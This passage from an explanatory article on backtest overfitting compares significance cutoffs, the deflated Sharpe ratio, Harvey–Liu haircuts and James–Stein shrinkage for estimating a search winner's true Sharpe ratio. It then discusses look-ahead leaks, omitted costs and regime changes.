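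At that strength, the rule found a real strategy less than 5% of the time, while search alone found one 76% of the time. Search alone would be the better policy unless a false strategy lost about three times as much as a real one gained. At 2.87, the rule gave up nearly 40% of the real discoveries to avoid a 1% error rate. These comparisons depend on every set containing five real strategies. In a set with none, every strategy adopted by search alone would be false.

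Much of this caution seems to come from the 0.95 cutoff, which is stricter than a 5% test when trials are independent. For 40 trials, it requires a t-statistic of about 3.8, which alone would produce adoption rates of about 4% and 60% in the two middle rows, close to what Zheng found. A test with a true 5% error rate would require about 3.0. By a rough calculation, this test would detect a real strategy about 26% of the time at a strength of 1.44 and 95% of the time at 2.87. At 1.44, about one in eight adoptions would be false.

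Zheng also found that the rule rejected every strategy, even real ones with a strength of 4, when the checks mistakenly used total returns instead of returns above the market. The market's daily volatility was about 2.1%, compared with 0.7% for the part of returns specific to each strategy, so market noise cut the t-statistics by a factor of three. With the mistake corrected, the rule adopted a real strategy 98% of the time. Without planted signals, a researcher would probably have concluded that the candidates were bad.

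A rating that detects planted signals may still fail in real markets. Santoni and colleagues' rating ranked a skilled strategy above a lucky one 98.9% of the time in simulations, barely better than the 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. On real data they had not used before, its correlation with later results was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. They point out that few strategies in that sample seemed to have any edge, in which case no rating could have predicted much.

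### Estimating the winner's true ratio

A significance test gives a yes or no, but an investor deciding how much to invest needs an estimate of the strategy's true Sharpe ratio. A strategy can fail the test and still be worth something. If true ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate for the strategy that scored 0.79 is about 0.46.

Pav compares several estimators for the winner of a search and recommends the James–Stein estimator. It applies regression to the mean, but calculates the amount from the trials themselves:

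estimate = average of all trials + s × (winner − average)

s ≈ 1 − (variance due to noise / variance of the trials' ratios)

with s set to zero if the result is negative. If the trials differ by no more than luck would produce, s is near zero and the winner gets the average. If they differ a great deal, the winner keeps most of its lead.

The earlier example of 100 trials over four years shows how this compares with the other corrections:

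| Standard deviation of true ratios | Winner's expected backtest | Expected true ratio | After subtracting the luck of a worthless search | After the Harvey–Liu haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 1.56 | 2.40 |

The James–Stein estimate would be very close to the expected true ratio in every row, because this example fits its assumptions. The Harvey–Liu figure is slightly too high throughout, which is respectable for a figure intended to measure significance. But it uses only the winner's ratio and the number of trials, so a backtest of 1.98 would get the same haircut even if the other trials showed no sign of skill.

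Pav also tested whether the estimates could rank the winners of different searches, as an investor choosing between research teams must. The searches used between 10 and 2,500 trials and between six months and eight years of data. The James–Stein estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true ratios, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.62 after subtracting the expected maximum and 0.21 for the raw backtests. The raw backtests did badly because trying many strategies on a short history produces a high ratio whether or not the team is any good.

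The recommendation reverses when the trials are very similar. With correlations between 0.75 and 0.9, the raw backtests ranked the winners better than the James–Stein estimates did, by 0.46 to 0.32. Suppose that 100 trials over four years have a correlation of 0.75, and that their true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each trial's ratio, but three-quarters of that is shared and does not make the trials differ. The estimator treats all the noise as independent, so it keeps 20% of the winner's lead when it should keep 80%. A researcher who knew the correlation could correct this by using only the unshared variance, 0.0625.

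Estimation also requires more information than the deflated Sharpe ratio, since it uses the average of the trials as well as their variance. A team with a complete log can calculate the estimate in a minute, but an investor who has only the seller's chart has to guess how much strategies of that kind usually differ.

### Leaks, costs and changed markets

All these methods correct for luck but assume that an investor could have earned the returns in the backtest. *What survives honest evaluation?* includes a strategy that uses the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the years used for design and 51.5 in the hold-out, and its deflated score was 1.00. Testing on the hold-out could not reveal the leak because the hold-out data had the same leak. A ratio that high would raise suspicion, but a smaller leak, such as outcomes slipping into tests of language models, could pass the same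 checks and look plausible.

Omitted trading costs have a similar effect. If every trial leaves out costs of 3% a year at a volatility of 10%, every Sharpe ratio is 0.3 too high. The hurdle does not change, because it depends on how much the trials differ. More data makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the 0.3 remains, until a worthless strategy looks significant. The James–Stein estimator does not help either, because it moves the winner's Sharpe ratio towards an average that is also 0.3 too high.

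A change of regime is harder to spot because the backtest may contain no error. If carry strategies really earned good returns for fifteen years, a carry backtest from that period should pass a correction for any reasonable number of trials, but the correction does not test whether those returns will continue. In the study of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, performance was weak outside the months of the COVID-19 market turmoil. Knowing the exact number of trials would not have helped an investor predict when the next such opportunity would come.
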